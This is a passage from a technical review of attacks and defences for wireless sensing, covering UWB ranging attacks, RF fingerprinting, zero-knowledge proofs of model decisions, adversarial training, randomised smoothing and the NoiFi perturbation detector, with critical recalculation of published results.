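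The *Ghost Peak* attacker learns how long a device waits before it replies and transmits at that moment. *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024) counters this by making the wait random. In tests on a commercial Qorvo chip, with 10,000 attacks in each case, the success rate fell from 0.3 per cent to zero in one mode of the sequence and from 60.67 per cent to zero in a weaker mode. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts are still compatible with a true rate of 0.03 per cent, roughly 300 times the rate that Leu and colleagues give for gates. The random delay also hides only when the reply will begin, so an attacker might wait for the reply's preamble and transmit over the sequence that follows it.

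Other attacks do not alter the sequence. In single-sided ranging, one device measures the round trip and subtracts the other's reply time, which it corrects for the difference between their clocks. *Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Capkun, 2023) shows that manipulating this correction can shorten distances by several metres on chips that comply with the standard. If the reply takes a millisecond, a false correction of 20 parts per million removes 20 nanoseconds from the round trip and 3 metres from the distance. A second attack in the paper also affects double-sided ranging, in which both devices measure a round trip. Its effect is negligible today but could become considerable under the new 802.15.4ab standard, for which the paper proposes a countermeasure.

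A secret sequence doesn't prevent jamming either. *UWBAD* (2024), which describes a jamming attack, points out that the sequence can't replace the public preamble, because the receiver can use the sequence only after synchronising.

### Why the ranging proof doesn't carry over to sensing

Secure ranging allows the measured distance to be too long, which at worst keeps a car locked when its owner is next to it, but the distance must never be much too short. Luo and colleagues can prove that it won't be, because nobody can send an unpredictable signal before receiving it.

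Sensing depends on paths that arrive after the direct signal, such as the reflection from a person, and the proof allows any number of these late paths. A metasurface, or a repeater that replays the signal after a short delay, adds another late path that carries the genuine sequence. The car lock ignores this path as an echo, but a presence sensor may report it as a person.

### Fingerprints of the hardware

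A receiver can also try to recognise a transmitter without a shared key, by flaws in the transmitter's hardware. The carrier frequency may be slightly off, or the two components that make up the signal may be slightly unbalanced. These flaws affect the channel estimate, and a neural network can learn to use them to tell transmitters apart. Sun and colleagues' detector for car radar applies a similar idea to the shape of the received signal.

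Identifying a transmitter by its hardware flaws is difficult because the room affects the same measurements. In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) represent the transmitter's flaws and the path to the receiver with a single quantity. A person walking through the room causes changes that a sensing model must detect but that must not alter a fingerprinting model's output.

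An attacker can pass as another device without reproducing its defects. The attacker only needs a signal that the network assigns to that device, and adversarial perturbations can provide one. Yuan and Sahay assume that nobody can mimic a fingerprint because the defects are too hard to reproduce, but they cite attacks on fingerprinting models that work with limited knowledge of the model and the channel. They also cite a transmitter that misled an eavesdropper's model by changing its own pilot.

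Their experiment offers some evidence that fingerprinting can resist such perturbations. The transmitter perturbs its signal to hide its identity from an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper analyses how the signal's frequencies change over time, and the perturbation falls in parts of this time-frequency pattern that matter little for identification. On recordings from real radios, the eavesdropper identified trusted devices about as well as the intended receiver did. However, the transmitter had computed its perturbation on a different model and didn't know about the eavesdropper's method, so the experiment didn't test an adaptive attacker.

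Fingerprinting also produces many errors when there is no attack. In *ZK-SenseLM*, Akgul, Eplik and colleagues (2025) recorded 30 consumer devices and tested whether models could reject devices they hadn't seen in training. The best model had an equal error rate of 7.1 per cent, which means it can be set to accept one unknown device in 14 and reject the same share of known ones. The UWB receiver's threshold, by contrast, can hold false acceptance to one in a million. All the models they compared did worse when the hardware revision changed. Their system's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 when they imitated the frequency drift that temperature causes. They don't give a separate figure for fingerprinting. They conclude that a fingerprint should count as one piece of context and shouldn't be enough to open a door.

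### Proofs from inside the device

Keys and fingerprints don't help once malware can edit the readings after reception. One remedy is trusted execution, in which the processor runs the sensing software in an isolated area that other software can't change. The processor computes a digest of the isolated program and signs the digest with a key built into the hardware, so a remote party can check which program is running. This protects the readings only once they enter the isolated area. If the radio chip's firmware computes the CSI and an ordinary driver passes it on, either can feed false readings to unmodified sensing software. To prevent this, the radio chip would have to sign its readings, and its firmware would need the same protection.

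Akgul and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The sensor or a nearby gateway produces the proof, and a site controller checks it before acting on the result. The proof establishes that some radio recording x and some set of model parameters exist for which four conditions hold:

| Condition | What the prover can't do afterwards |
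|---|---|
| The prover has committed to a compressed form of the features that the model extracts from x | Swap the features for others |
| The model's digest and its confidence threshold match the registered ones | Use an older model or a lower threshold |
| The proof contains the time window and a number used only once | Present an old proof as a new one |
| The model and the decision rule, applied to x, give the reported action | Report a different action |

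The controller doesn't see the recording x, and none of the four conditions requires x to come from the antenna. If malware replaces the recording of a fall with one of an empty room before the model runs, the sensor can produce a valid proof that the registered model classified the room as empty. Akgul and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the prover follows the protocol, even if it is curious about the data. The system therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the device's readings are authentic. The proof also shows only that the model is the registered one, so it is just as valid if that model contains a backdoor.

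In tests of manipulations that the proof does cover, Akgul and colleagues lowered the threshold, installed an older model and resubmitted old proofs. The verifier accepted none of these attempts, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. When the model is unsure and abstains, the system skips the proof of the decision. Malware could therefore try to replace an alarm with an abstention, so the site has to treat abstentions with suspicion. Akgul and colleagues suggest refusing access or raising an alarm for a person to confirm.

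The reported overhead is low. On a laptop, proving one decision took 18.5 milliseconds and 1.1 gigabytes of memory, verifying it took 1.2 milliseconds, and the proof took up 32 kilobytes. Processing eight decisions together reduced the proving time to 10.9 milliseconds and the proof size to 17 kilobytes per decision. When the sensor ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, a gateway did the work in 8.9 milliseconds. With quarter-second windows that overlap by half, a sensor makes about eight decisions a second, so storing every individual proof would take about 22 gigabytes a day.

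These timings need independent confirmation. In describing their method, Akgul and colleagues say a proof for a window of this length takes from under a second to a few seconds on a modest gateway. At one second per proof, a gateway would fall behind a single sensor that needs eight proofs per second.

Akgul and colleagues also tested a replay of the radio signal itself, mixing old recordings at low strength into what the receiver measured. The time check doesn't detect this, because an old signal received in the current time window yields a fresh, valid proof. The F1 score fell by 0.07, and the share of decisions on which the model abstained rose by 9.1 percentage points. Any protection against this attack came from the model abstaining when it was uncertain.

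## Do adversarial training and randomised smoothing make the model robust?

A signal can come from an authentic transmitter, pass through untampered firmware and still carry a perturbation that misleads the model. A defender can respond by training the model on attacked examples (adversarial training) or by running it on many noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote (randomised smoothing). Both methods come from image recognition and are meant for small changes to the input. They do nothing against a metasurface that replays an entire fall, because a model that reports a fall has classified that input correctly.

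Small changes to a CSI sample can do harm because it has so many entries. Yang, Zou and Xie (2022) explain this in *SecureSense* with a single linear unit, which multiplies each entry of the input by a weight and adds the results. An NTU-Fi sample of 500 points in time has 171,000 entries. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and an attacker moves every entry by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 1.71. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by 0.004.

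### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average error on the training recordings small. Adversarial training makes the error small on the worst version of each recording that the attacker's budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where E is the average over the recordings x and their true labels y. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so the training software runs a gradient attack and treats its result as the worst case.

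A training step starts with a batch of a few dozen recordings. With the model's parameters fixed, the software adds a small random perturbation to each recording. It calculates how the model's error depends on each entry in the recording, moves the perturbation in the direction that increases the error, and shrinks it if it exceeds the budget. Repeating this several times produces an attacked copy of each recording. The software then adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on the attacked copies, using their true labels. This changes the model slightly, so the software has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

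Adversarial training requires a lot of computation. In the first version of their Wi-Fi benchmark, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used 20 steps from each of five starting points, or about 100 gradient calculations per model update. The method also provides no proof of robustness. If the gradient search misses a damaging perturbation during training, the model isn't trained to resist it.

Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and data augmentation improved Wi-Fi activity recognition only marginally. They explain that the defender doesn't know how strong the attacker's perturbation will be, and that training for every possible strength takes too long. They add that learning from attacked examples interferes with learning the task itself, so the model may do both poorly unless someone tunes the training by hand.

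Their alternative, SecureSense, trains the model for consistency. The software makes several attacked versions of each recording, some with random noise and some with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The model assigns a probability to every activity for the original and for each of the N attacked versions. SecureSense averages these N + 1 sets of probabilities into p̄ and penalises the model for the distance of each set from the average:

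L_JS = (1/(N + 1)) · Σ KL(pⱼ‖p̄),

where the sum includes the original, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model still has to get the original's label right, but for the attacked versions it is pulled towards agreement and not towards a fixed label, which Yang and colleagues found easier to optimise. Comparing with the average also keeps the number of penalties down. With four kinds of attack there are five sets of probabilities, which would make ten pairs to compare with each other but only five comparisons with the average.

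Yang and colleagues designed SecureSense to withstand random noise, one-step gradient attacks and a "bimodal" attack that applies the gradient step and then adds noise. They also considered attacks on a single antenna or subcarrier. They report that the trained model copes with attack settings not used in training. But these attacks are weak tests. Random noise isn't aimed at the model's weak points, and adding it to a one-step attack doesn't improve the search for them. A model can learn to make the first gradient step useless while remaining vulnerable to a many-step attack, so consistency training needs to be tested against many-step attacks by an attacker who knows the method.

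### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the ordinary model f in place and changes how the system uses it. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and reports the label with the most votes. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, give the certified radius for a choice between two labels as

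R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 that is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 the radius is therefore about 0.58, and no perturbation with a smaller norm can change the outcome of the vote.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between the two labels. If the boundary lies at distance R from the input, a noisy copy crosses it only when the noise toward the boundary exceeds R, so the share of copies on the same side as the input is p = Φ(R/σ). Solving for R gives the formula. For a boundary of any other shape with the same p, an attacker has to move the input at least as far to tie the vote.

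Maho and colleagues point out that smoothing a linear classifier doesn't change its answers, so the vote among noisy copies only measures the input's distance from the boundary. Smoothing improves the classifier where the wrong label occupies a narrow pocket near the input, because most noisy copies of a point in the pocket fall outside it and get the right label, which then wins the vote.

The radius holds for the exact p, which would take infinitely many copies to measure, so the defender counts votes from a limited number of copies and uses a lower confidence limit for p. According to Maho and colleagues, published work has used from 100 to 100,000 copies. The table shows the largest radius that each number of copies can certify at σ = 0.25 and 99.9 per cent confidence, assuming that every copy gets the same label. The times assume that the model needs one millisecond per copy.

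| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Largest certified radius | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 100 seconds |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius two and a half times as large. Raising σ enlarges the radius in proportion, but the model then has to classify noisier inputs. In image experiments by Maho and colleagues, a σ of 0.05 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by 3 per cent, and a σ of 0.15 reduced it by 12 per cent. A network trained on noisy images lost about 12 per cent at a σ of 0.25.

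### Smoothing for radio signals

The first radio models to use smoothing were modulation classifiers, which identify how a transmitter encodes its data. They are used for communication rather than sensing, but they take raw radio samples and are vulnerable to the same kind of perturbation. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues trained such a classifier on a public set of 220,000 short recordings with 11 types of modulation. (This Kim is not the lead author of the 2026 attack on Wi-Fi pilots.) They added ten noisy copies of each sample to the training set. Small amounts of noise (σ = 0.001 or 0.005) raised accuracy at every attack strength they tested. More noise helped against strong perturbations but made the classifier more vulnerable to weak ones.

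They also tried the vote on individual attacked signals, using 20 noisy copies of each. One was a QAM64 signal that the attacker had perturbed to look like QAM16. The model classified 14 copies as QAM64 and six as QAM16. The system answers only if a statistical test rules out an even split at 95 per cent confidence. With 14 votes out of 20, the p-value is 0.115, so the system abstained. Fifteen votes would have been enough. The model classified all 20 copies of a second signal correctly, and the system certified the answer.

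That certificate offers limited protection. If 20 out of 20 votes agree, p is at least 0.86 at 95 per cent confidence, and with σ = 0.001 the certified radius is about 0.001. The radius is also centred on the received signal, which includes any perturbation, so the clean signal is guaranteed to have the same label only if the perturbation was smaller than the radius. An attacker who pushes the signal well past the decision boundary can get a unanimous vote and a certificate for the wrong label.

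*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds a low-pass filter, which removes fast variations from a signal and keeps slow ones. In the same public dataset, the paper found that the energy of clean signals is mostly at low frequencies, while that of adversarial perturbations is spread out. If the filter is applied after the noise, it counts as part of the model and the certificate is unchanged. If it is applied before the noise, the certified radius changes from R to R/K, where K is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

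Filtering combined with noise raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.37 per cent for one-step attacks and 18.21 per cent for multi-step attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed adversarial training, especially against strong perturbations. But for adversarial training, they computed the attacks on a finished model, added them to the data and trained again. This is weaker than the min-max method, which recomputes the attacks as the model changes.

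Averaged over the 11 modulation types, the filter weakened the perturbation by 2.47 dB and the clean signal by 1.94 dB, which improves the signal-to-perturbation ratio by only half a decibel. For single-sideband AM, it removed 9.79 dB of the signal and 2.99 dB of the perturbation, which made the ratio worse. The average improvement seems too small to explain the 19 per cent gain in accuracy. Training on filtered signals probably contributes, and it may also help that the attacks weren't designed to counter the filter. An attacker who includes the filter in the gradient calculation will get a perturbation made of slow variations, which the filter lets through. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

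Their certificate would still hold against it, but the radius it guarantees is unclear. They settled on σ = 0.001 and call this the noise variance, although σ is the standard deviation in their formulas. With 10,000 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence, the largest possible radius is about 0.003 if 0.001 is the standard deviation and 0.1 if it is the variance. The attacks they tried had budgets between 0.005 and 0.03, so the guarantee covers none of them if 0.001 is the standard deviation.

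### How smoothing holds up in practice

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed image classifiers to test smoothing as a working defence. Their attackers could see only the label the system returned, and used up to 2,000 queries for each of 200 images. Three leading black-box attacks succeeded only with changes at least 30 times larger than the certified radius. Adding more noise hardly improved the defence and reduced accuracy. The defence worked better with fewer noisy copies of each image, although using fewer gives a smaller certified radius.

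The last result is suspect because the attacks had not been adapted to the randomness in the vote. Black-box attacks of this kind search for the exact boundary between two labels by testing points on either side. With few copies, the vote near the boundary is almost random, so the same point can get different labels on repeated queries, which misleads the search. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority label, or run a white-box attack that averages over the noise.

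Randomness can help an attacker who gets many tries. Suppose each noisy copy of an attacked input has a 40 per cent chance of receiving the wrong label. In a majority vote between two labels, the wrong one wins about 1.7 per cent of the time with 100 copies, but almost 13 per cent of the time with 20. A sensor that uses 20 copies and makes eight decisions a second, with new noise each time, would make about one mistake every second, which is enough to trigger an alarm if the system acts on single decisions.

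### The University College London benchmark

The broadest test of both defences on Wi-Fi sensing is the benchmark by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes at University College London. Its current version covers five model architectures, from simple networks to high-capacity sequence and vision models. It uses four datasets, one for activity recognition and one for person identification from each of NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench. All attacks edit the channel data in software, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes acknowledge that they ran none over the air. The table shows the results for activity recognition, averaged over the models. The attack success rates are also averaged over several budgets, while both defences were tested against attacks with a budget of 10 dB.

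| Measure | NTU-Fi | CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| White-box success, no defence | 53.5 per cent | 75.4 per cent |
| The same with physical constraints | 27.1 per cent | 19.3 per cent |
| Robust accuracy after adversarial training | 36.3 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Robust accuracy with smoothing | 28.6 per cent | 22.5 per cent |

On person identification, robust accuracy after adversarial training was over 98 per cent. The experimental set-up explains much of this result, and much of the defences' apparent failure on the other task.

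The models were trained with perturbations of 20 dB but tested against perturbations of 10 dB, which are 3.16 times larger in norm and carry ten times the energy. The test is fair as a warning, because an attacker doesn't have to keep to the perturbation size used in training. However, it doesn't show how well adversarial training works at the size it was meant for.

The first version of the paper included such a matched test, with 20 dB in both training and attack, on NTU-Fi and an older activity dataset called UT-HAR. That test used different models and reported F1 scores, so its results are only roughly comparable with the current figures.

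| Dataset and models | F1 on clean recordings | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR, small models | 75.4 per cent | 59.5 per cent |
| UT-HAR, large models | 97.8 per cent | 89.0 per cent |
| NTU-Fi activity, small models | 95.0 per cent | 76.3 per cent |
| NTU-Fi activity, large models | 97.6 per cent | 84.2 per cent |
| NTU-Fi identification, small models | 91.8 per cent | 72.0 per cent |
| NTU-Fi identification, large models | 98.4 per cent | 91.2 per cent |

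Adversarial training looks useful at the matched budget, and it did not visibly reduce the large models' performance on clean recordings. However, the small models' clean F1 score on UT-HAR dropped from an average of about 94 per cent to 75.4 per cent.

It is unclear whether adversarial training helped at 10 dB, where it left 36.3 per cent of inputs intact. Without a defence, white-box attacks on NTU-Fi activity recognition succeeded in 64.8 per cent of attempts at 5 dB, leaving about 35 per cent intact even though 5 dB is a larger attack budget. The two experiments may have used attacks of different strength, so the gain could be larger than these numbers suggest. Guessing among six activities would be correct about 17 per cent of the time.

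The obvious next step is to train at 10 dB, but the distance between recordings with different labels limits what this can achieve. If two such recordings lie less than 2ε apart, some input lies within ε of both. A model can give that input only one label, so it cannot be robust for both recordings. At 10 dB, 2ε is 63 per cent of a recording's norm. Measuring the distance between the most similar recordings of different activities would show whether a robust model is possible at that budget before anyone trains one.

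Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report a certified accuracy for randomised smoothing that is higher than the robust accuracy. Certified accuracy counts only the inputs whose classification no attack within the radius can change, so it cannot exceed the accuracy against any real attack of that size. The two figures must therefore refer to very different sizes of change.

The paper doesn't state σ or the units of the radius, but the scale can be estimated. The first version standardised the data so that each entry had a variance of 1. If the current version does the same, an NTU-Fi sample with 171,000 entries has a norm of about √171,000, or 414, and a 10 dB attack can use a perturbation with a norm of up to 131. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius would be 0.58, which is about 225 times smaller and corresponds to a budget of 57 dB. If the samples were half as long, the radius would still be about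 160 times too small to cover a 10 dB attack.

No practical choice of σ closes this gap. To certify a norm of 131 at p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 56, which means noise 56 times as strong as the signal. The difficulty is that each sample has so many entries. Noise with σ = 0.25 disturbs every entry, so its norm over the whole sample is already 103, yet it protects against a shift of only 0.58 in the direction an attacker would choose. The accuracies of 28.6 and 22.5 per cent are therefore ordinary test results far outside the guarantee, and a better attack could lower them.

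The identification models faced targeted attacks, while the activity models faced untargeted ones. Targeted attacks are harder because the model must output the specific wrong label the attacker chose, and identification has many other labels it could output instead (NTU-Fi has 14 people). On CSI-Bench, targeted attacks against undefended identification models succeeded in only 2.2 per cent of attempts, so a robust accuracy above 98 per cent after adversarial training is hardly an improvement.

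Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification has a stark inherent resistance to attack. The first version gives reason for doubt, because it tested identification against both targeted and untargeted attacks. On NTU-Fi identification, targeted attacks succeeded in 33.8 per cent of attempts and untargeted ones in 57.4 per cent, not far below the 61.3 per cent for untargeted attacks on activity recognition. The untargeted average includes a second attack method, which accounts for some of the difference between the two identification rates. The targeted rate may be the relevant one for a door lock, since an intruder wants to pass as a resident. The untargeted rate may matter more for a system that should raise an alarm about strangers, since an intruder can avoid the alarm by being identified as any resident.

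Results differ so much between models that the averages describe few of them well, and someone who installs a sensor needs the result for the one model it uses. In the first version, attacks on NTU-Fi activity recognition at 10 dB succeeded in 61.1 per cent of attempts, with a standard deviation of 45.6 percentage points across models and attack methods. Percentages with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 48.8, which they reach only if every value is 0 or 100. For most combinations of model and attack method, the attack must therefore have failed almost always or succeeded almost always.

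### Which models resist best

The two versions of the benchmark have conflicting findings on whether smaller models are more robust. The current version concludes that simple architectures resist attacks better than large sequence and vision models. In the first version, three small models with 29,000 to 82,000 parameters were easier to fool than three large ones with 227,000 to 11 million.

The models in the first version differed in more than size. All three small ones classified short summaries of the recordings, produced by the same kind of compression network. At 10 dB, untargeted perturbations computed on one small model fooled another in 83.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 16.2 per cent among the large models. So the small models shared a weakness, which may have come from the compression. Neither version shows that adding or removing parameters will make a model safer.

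### What the physical constraints mean

The first version of the benchmark spells out how Gopalakrishnan and Hailes make a perturbation resemble a real change in the channel. The software first mixes the values on different subcarriers with weights that fall off with their separation in frequency:

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−(2πτ|fᵢ − fⱼ|)²),

where τ is the delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the reflections arrive. With a τ of 50 nanoseconds and Wi-Fi's usual spacing of 312.5 kHz, the weight is 0.99 for neighbouring subcarriers, 0.38 for subcarriers ten places apart and 0.02 at twenty. The software then blurs the perturbation in time and matches it across antennas. It also penalises perturbations that make the attacked data differ statistically from clean data. Finally, it rescales the result to the budget.

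These constraints cut the success rate by half on NTU-Fi and by three quarters on CSI-Bench. In the first version, they had cut it to 0.2 per cent on both activity datasets. The success rate of attacks with a single universal perturbation also varied widely. It was 48.3 per cent without constraints, 22.4 per cent when the software preserved the channel's correlations, and 0.8 per cent when it also averaged the perturbation over batches of recordings. The measured success rates therefore depend on the code that implements the constraints as well as on physics.

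One likely cause is that the operation in the first version isn't strictly a projection. A projection doesn't change a perturbation that already satisfies the constraints, but a blur makes a smooth signal smoother every time. The attack applied the operation after each of its 100 steps. A Gaussian blur repeated 100 times is ten times as wide as a single one, so the earliest contributions ended up far smoother than a real channel requires. The attacker could avoid this by searching for an unblurred pattern and blurring it once, inside the gradient calculation. Until someone tries that, the constrained rates are best read as a minimum.

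The constraints also fit some attackers better than others. A reflector can only change the signal as it travels through the room, so the changes it produces must be smooth. A radio can send a different value on every subcarrier and in every packet, and malware can write any values. These attackers need smooth changes only to avoid notice, so the smoothness constraint protects the system only if a run-time detector rejects measurements that are too rough.

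The constrained attacks also suggest how well a low-pass filter would work against an attacker who expects it, because a smooth perturbation passes through the filter with little loss. On NTU-Fi, smooth perturbations still succeeded in more than a quarter of attempts.

### The cost on a small device

Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training. The finished model has the same size and speed as an ordinarily trained one, which suits a router or a smart plug. Memory use depends on the choice of model. At four bytes per parameter, the largest network in the first version of the benchmark needs about 45 megabytes for its parameters, a simple convolutional network called LeNet 2.5 megabytes, and the smallest model 115 kilobytes.

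Smoothing needs no extra memory if the device classifies the noisy copies one after another, but each copy adds running time. A sensor that makes eight decisions a second has 125 milliseconds for each. The model would have to classify each copy in 1.25 milliseconds if it used 100 copies, and in 12.5 microseconds if it used the 10,000 that Zhang and colleagues used for their certificates. A home device could vote over a few dozen copies, with certification done in the laboratory, where time matters less. The certificates would then cover only test recordings and give the household no guarantee about new measurements.

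## Can manipulated inputs be detected before the model acts on them?

A detector tests each input before the system acts on the model's answer, without changing the trained model. A manufacturer could add one to sensors already in people's homes, and it would harm performance on clean recordings only when it wrongly rejected them. NoiFi, which Shahriar and colleagues presented at the computer security conference ASIA CCS in June 2026, is a recent example for Wi-Fi sensing.

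NoiFi relies on the order of values mattering in an adversarial perturbation but not in ordinary noise. The attacker computes a value for each entry of the input to suit the model, so each value has to stay in its place, whereas rearranging the values in ordinary noise gives more ordinary noise.

### Shuffling the noise

NoiFi processes every input x in four steps:

1. A denoising autoencoder A, a network that has learned to remove noise, reconstructs the clean recording. The difference between the input and the reconstruction, η = x − A(x), is the extracted noise.
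2. The software shuffles the entries of η at random, five times. The copies η₁ to η₅ contain the same values in different places.
3. The classifier, cut off before its last layer, converts η and each shuffled copy into 512 numbers, called features.
4. The software computes the average distance between the features of η and those of the copies, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

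If F stands for the shortened classifier, the anomaly score is

α(η) = (1/5) Σ ‖F(η) − F(ηᵢ)‖₂.

A single linear unit illustrates why shuffling separates an attacker's noise from random noise. A recording in UT-HAR has 90 channels and 500 points in time, or 45,000 entries. If the attacker gives every change the same sign as the weight it is multiplied by, all 45,000 contributions add up. After a shuffle, about half of them have the wrong sign, and the sum typically shrinks by a factor of √45,000, or about 212. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights to begin with, so its sum is small both before and after the shuffle.

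Shahriar and colleagues trained the autoencoder to recover clean recordings from copies with weak Gaussian noise added. The defender therefore needs a small set of trusted recordings covering every activity, and uses the same set to choose the threshold. The procedure takes about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. It would be slower on a router, but it runs the classifier only six extra times, while certified smoothing requires hundreds or thousands of runs.

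The paper also proves that ordinary noise scores low and adversarial noise scores high, assuming that the classifier has learned to discard everything in its input that doesn't help predict the label. Real networks learn to be accurate, which doesn't require discarding all of that, so the proof helps explain why the method works but doesn't guarantee that it will. The method would also miss a perturbation that adds the same amount to every entry, because shuffling doesn't change it and it would score zero. Such a crude change may not fool many classifiers, but an attacker can look for a perturbation between this one and a fully aligned one.

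### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on UT-HAR, which covers seven human activities, and on RoboFiSense, which covers eight movements of a robot arm. They generated 100 perturbations with each of four attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, the many-step attacks BIM and PGD, and a universal perturbation. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 0.93 and 1.00. The table gives the white-box results, with the share of attacks each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

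| Dataset and attack | AUC of NoiFi | Caught by NoiFi | Caught by NoiSec | Caught by MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR, one-step | 0.960 | 45 per cent | 29 per cent | 98 per cent |
| UT-HAR, BIM | 1.000 | 100 per cent | 99 per cent | 6 per cent |
| UT-HAR, PGD | 1.000 | 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 3 per cent |
| UT-HAR, universal | 1.000 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 4 per cent |
| RoboFiSense, one-step | 1.000 | 100 per cent | 27 per cent | 30 per cent |
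| RoboFiSense, BIM | 1.000 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 4 per cent |
| RoboFiSense, PGD | 1.000 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 3 per cent |
| RoboFiSense, universal | 1.000 | 100 per cent | 95 per cent | 51 per cent |

The first row shows that a high AUC can be misleading: NoiFi missed 55 of the 100 perturbations despite an AUC of 0.960. The paper attributes this to the weakness of one-step attacks, which left some inputs hardly adversarial. That explains at most 28 of the misses, because the attack fooled the classifier 72 times out of 100. At least 27 perturbations therefore fooled the classifier without raising an alarm.

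Stronger attacks are sometimes harder to detect than weak ones. When Shahriar and colleagues switched to a ResNet classifier on RoboFiSense, NoiFi separated one-step attacks perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.929 for BIM and 0.947 for PGD, which are iterative attacks. They don't report how many BIM and PGD attacks it would catch at a low false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain. With 100 harmless inputs, a single false alarm gives a measured rate of 1 per cent, but the true rate could still be 5 per cent.

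### What the test counted as harmless

The researchers made the harmless inputs by adding shuffled adversarial perturbations to clean recordings. This harmless noise is exactly as strong as the attack, so a detector can't succeed just by measuring energy. But the test is partly circular, because NoiFi works by shuffling the noise and checking whether anything changes, and shuffling already shuffled noise should change very little.

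Noise in a real room is structured. Another network's transmission disturbs neighbouring subcarriers together, and a change in the receiver's gain affects a whole column of the matrix. The autoencoder's errors are also structured. If a visitor walks in a way the training recordings don't include, part of the walk may end up in η. Because the classifier responds to walking and the shuffle destroys that pattern, NoiFi might then raise a false alarm. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder depends on representative training data, but they report no false-alarm rate for a new room or for unaltered recordings.

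NoiFi was also tested on distinguishing BIM from three other kinds of harmless noise. Its AUC was 1.000 with Gaussian noise, 0.986 with impulse noise, which replaced about 1 per cent of the entries with random values, and 0.979 with burst noise, which disturbed small patches of the matrix. By this measure, NoiFi performed only slightly worse when the noise was structured.

### MagNet and NoiSec

MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, also compares an input with its reconstruction by an autoencoder, but measures the size of the difference. That put it at a disadvantage in this test, because the harmless noise was as large as the attack noise. Most clean recordings would have much less noise in ordinary use, so MagNet might do better than the table suggests. Even so, it detected more than twice as many one-step attacks on UT-HAR as NoiFi did.

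NoiSec is an earlier detector from much of the same team. Like NoiFi, it extracts the noise and uses the classifier to compute the noise's features. But NoiSec compares those features with a fixed model of normal noise, learned from Gaussian noise, while NoiFi makes a new comparison set from each input. This difference matters when the harmless noise isn't Gaussian. NoiSec's AUC against BIM fell to 0.936 with impulse noise and 0.904 with burst noise.

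The older detector, NoiSec, sometimes did better than NoiFi on perturbations computed with a substitute model. On UT-HAR, NoiSec caught all of the one-step attacks and 93 per cent of the PGD attacks, while NoiFi caught 45 and 84 per cent. On RoboFiSense, NoiFi caught at least 93 per cent of each type of attack, while NoiSec caught 14 per cent of the one-step attacks and 20 per cent of the universal ones.

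Shahriar and colleagues claim that NoiFi improves average recall, the share of attacks caught, by about 97 per cent over NoiSec in the white-box tests and 147 per cent in the black-box tests. Their detailed results don't support this. Averaged over both datasets and all four attacks, NoiFi caught 93 per cent of the white-box attacks and NoiSec 81 per cent, an improvement of about 15 per cent. For black-box attacks, the averages are 89 and 77 per cent, an improvement of about 16 per cent. (The precision figures in the same comparison just repeat the AUC, which looks like a copying error.)

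### An attacker who knows about the shuffle

NoiFi's adaptive test deserves some credit, because it attacks the defence's central idea. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − w·α(δ),

where the first term is the classifier's error and w is the weight given to stealth. Because the shuffles are random, the attack uses expectation over transformation, with ten draws per step. Shahriar and colleagues tried nine weights from 0 to 100 and let the attacker change each entry by up to 0.05 at the tightest budget and 0.15 at the loosest, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each input, they generated ten candidates and kept the one that fooled the classifier with the lowest score.

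As the weight on stealth rose, the attack fooled the classifier less often. NoiFi's AUC stayed close to 1 at every weight and budget. The researchers conclude that an attack trades harm for stealth, because a perturbation that behaves like random noise does as little damage as random noise.

The test also helps to address the doubt that NoiFi may detect only large perturbations. The UT-HAR perturbations in the main test had a norm of about 130, which is large if those recordings were also on a scale from 0 to 1, because no recording could then have a norm above 212. The adaptive perturbations had a norm of at most 32, and NoiFi still separated them from harmless noise.

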